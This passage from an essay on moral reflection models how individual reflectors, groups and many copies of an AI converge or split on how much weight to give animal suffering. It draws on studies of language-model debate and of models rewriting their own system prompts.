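Social pressure can also act as an anchor. In Forethought's example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* discusses the philosopher Michael Smith's claim that convergence in past moral debates is evidence of moral truth, and offers other explanations that don't require moral truth. A Mormon who learns this history today might still reject polygamy for good reasons of her own, and so endorse the result despite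 its origin. But if her only reason was the revelation, learning about the pressure should trouble her.

Some pressure has come from victims of injustice who protested, went on strike and argued for their rights. Forethought points out that chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. So reflectors deciding how much weight to give animal suffering lack a source of correction that they had on many earlier questions.

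### How the definitions depend on one another

None of the skills in the model shows which endpoint is right. Each skill needs a standard that it doesn't supply, and the obvious source is usually another definition.

The pork eater made an error about "suffering" only if there is a standard for using the word, and people may dispute that standard. Cooper and colleagues used expert raters as their standard, and they suspect that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. A model that uses accepted opinion as its standard can't detect an error that nearly everyone makes.

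Measuring calibration requires scoring claims as true or false, which is easiest on the same checkable questions that supply a method's record. Someone deciding whether to stay undecided needs well-calibrated predictions of how much she would learn by waiting. Judging competence by results requires choosing which results count, and the reflectors may disagree about exactly that. Carlsmith's definition needs an account of good reflection, and the natural one relies on the other definitions because it refers to sensible methods, well-placed confidence and the absence of conceptual errors.

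The six can still be useful despite this circle, because a reflector who is already fairly good at one of these skills can use it to improve at another, as when someone who has learned to be calibrated about facts becomes better at judging how long to wait. But the dependence between the skills is a reason not to treat any one of them as sufficient, and it allows a flaw to spread. If the raters who define conceptual errors share a prejudice, an AI trained to catch those errors and tested for competence by the same raters will pass with the prejudice intact.

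Most of the definitions require a reflector to examine her own reasoning as well as the question. The exception is competence by results, which leaves that examination to whoever evaluates her record.

### A person, a group and many copies

Judged by stability, the original rule works well for one person. Unless she starts exactly on the line, her view settles at an extreme, and there is no second reflector to disagree with her. Calibration is probably her most useful skill, because without a second reflector who started elsewhere, she has little else to alert her that a different start would have led to a different answer.

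A group can stay divided after every member has reached a stable view. This happened in simulations by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, who concluded that philosophers had underestimated this difficulty.

A group's conclusion can depend on whether its members discuss a question before or after reflecting on it. Suppose five people start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. If they first talk until they all hold the average, 0.42, and then reflect, they all end at 0. If they reflect separately first, two end near 0 and three near 1. Their average is then 0.6, and if they adopt it and reflect again, they all end at 1. The six definitions describe the skills of a single reflector, and none implies when she should listen to others. Even a group of competent people could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on this order.

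Members of a group can also agree on a verdict for different reasons, which a single weight can't represent. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of language models debated who was to blame in moral conflicts. Pairs that agreed on a verdict cited more similar values than pairs that disagreed, but typically shared only about three in five. Some models that changed their verdict then cited values that only their opponent had mentioned at first, so they had adopted some of the opponent's reasons along with the verdict. This doesn't show whether those reasons were good.

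Many copies of one AI have the same starting point and the same rule, so they would agree in the model without any skill. Real copies vary a little. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model could draft a new version, test it in conversations, adopt it, or declare that it was finished. Each model completed three runs under each of three sets of instructions, for 54 runs in all.

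Whether a model stopped depended more on the model than on its instructions. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. The values in a model's final prompts overlapped more with those from its other runs (0.59 on average, where 1 means identical) than with those from other models (0.48). Stroganov could also ask five of the six models about their values without any rewriting, and each one's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The models apparently ended up near where they started, much as the pork eater and her friend do.

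The models were poor judges of whether they had improved. In a later test, GPT-4o compared answers written under successive versions of its prompt, and in all 20 comparisons its preference depended on which answer it saw first. GPT-5.1 preferred the older version's answer eight times and the newer version's three times. In 631 notes on their tests and decisions, the models never considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance, which is a failure of calibration. The study measured the values that models wrote down, not how they behaved, and it had no outside standard of improvement. Stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested.

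Giving copies the same books in different orders is most revealing when the copies start near the dividing line. Suppose the order shifts a copy's starting weight at random, typically by about 0.05. Almost all copies that would otherwise start at 0.8 will end at 1, but about a third of those that would otherwise start at 0.52 will end at 0.

### What the model leaves out

Real reflectors have values that don't fit on one scale, and they come across arguments that change the question they are asking. The pork eater might stop thinking in terms of a weight for suffering and decide that what matters is whether animals have plans or relationships. Many people also settle on a middle position, which the original rule allows only for someone exactly on the line.

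The model separates a reflector's starting point from her method, a distinction that Carlsmith notes is often unclear in practice. Two people who disagree about whether a painless death harms a pig may have started with different concepts of harm, or with the same concept and extended it differently. The rules in the model are also fixed, whereas a real reflector can revise her method partway through, perhaps by deciding that ties should no longer favor the status quo.

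Finally, the model leaves out what people do while they reflect. A reflector who passes through 0.03 on the way to a better view could do lasting harm if she signs the animal foundation's charter in the meantime.
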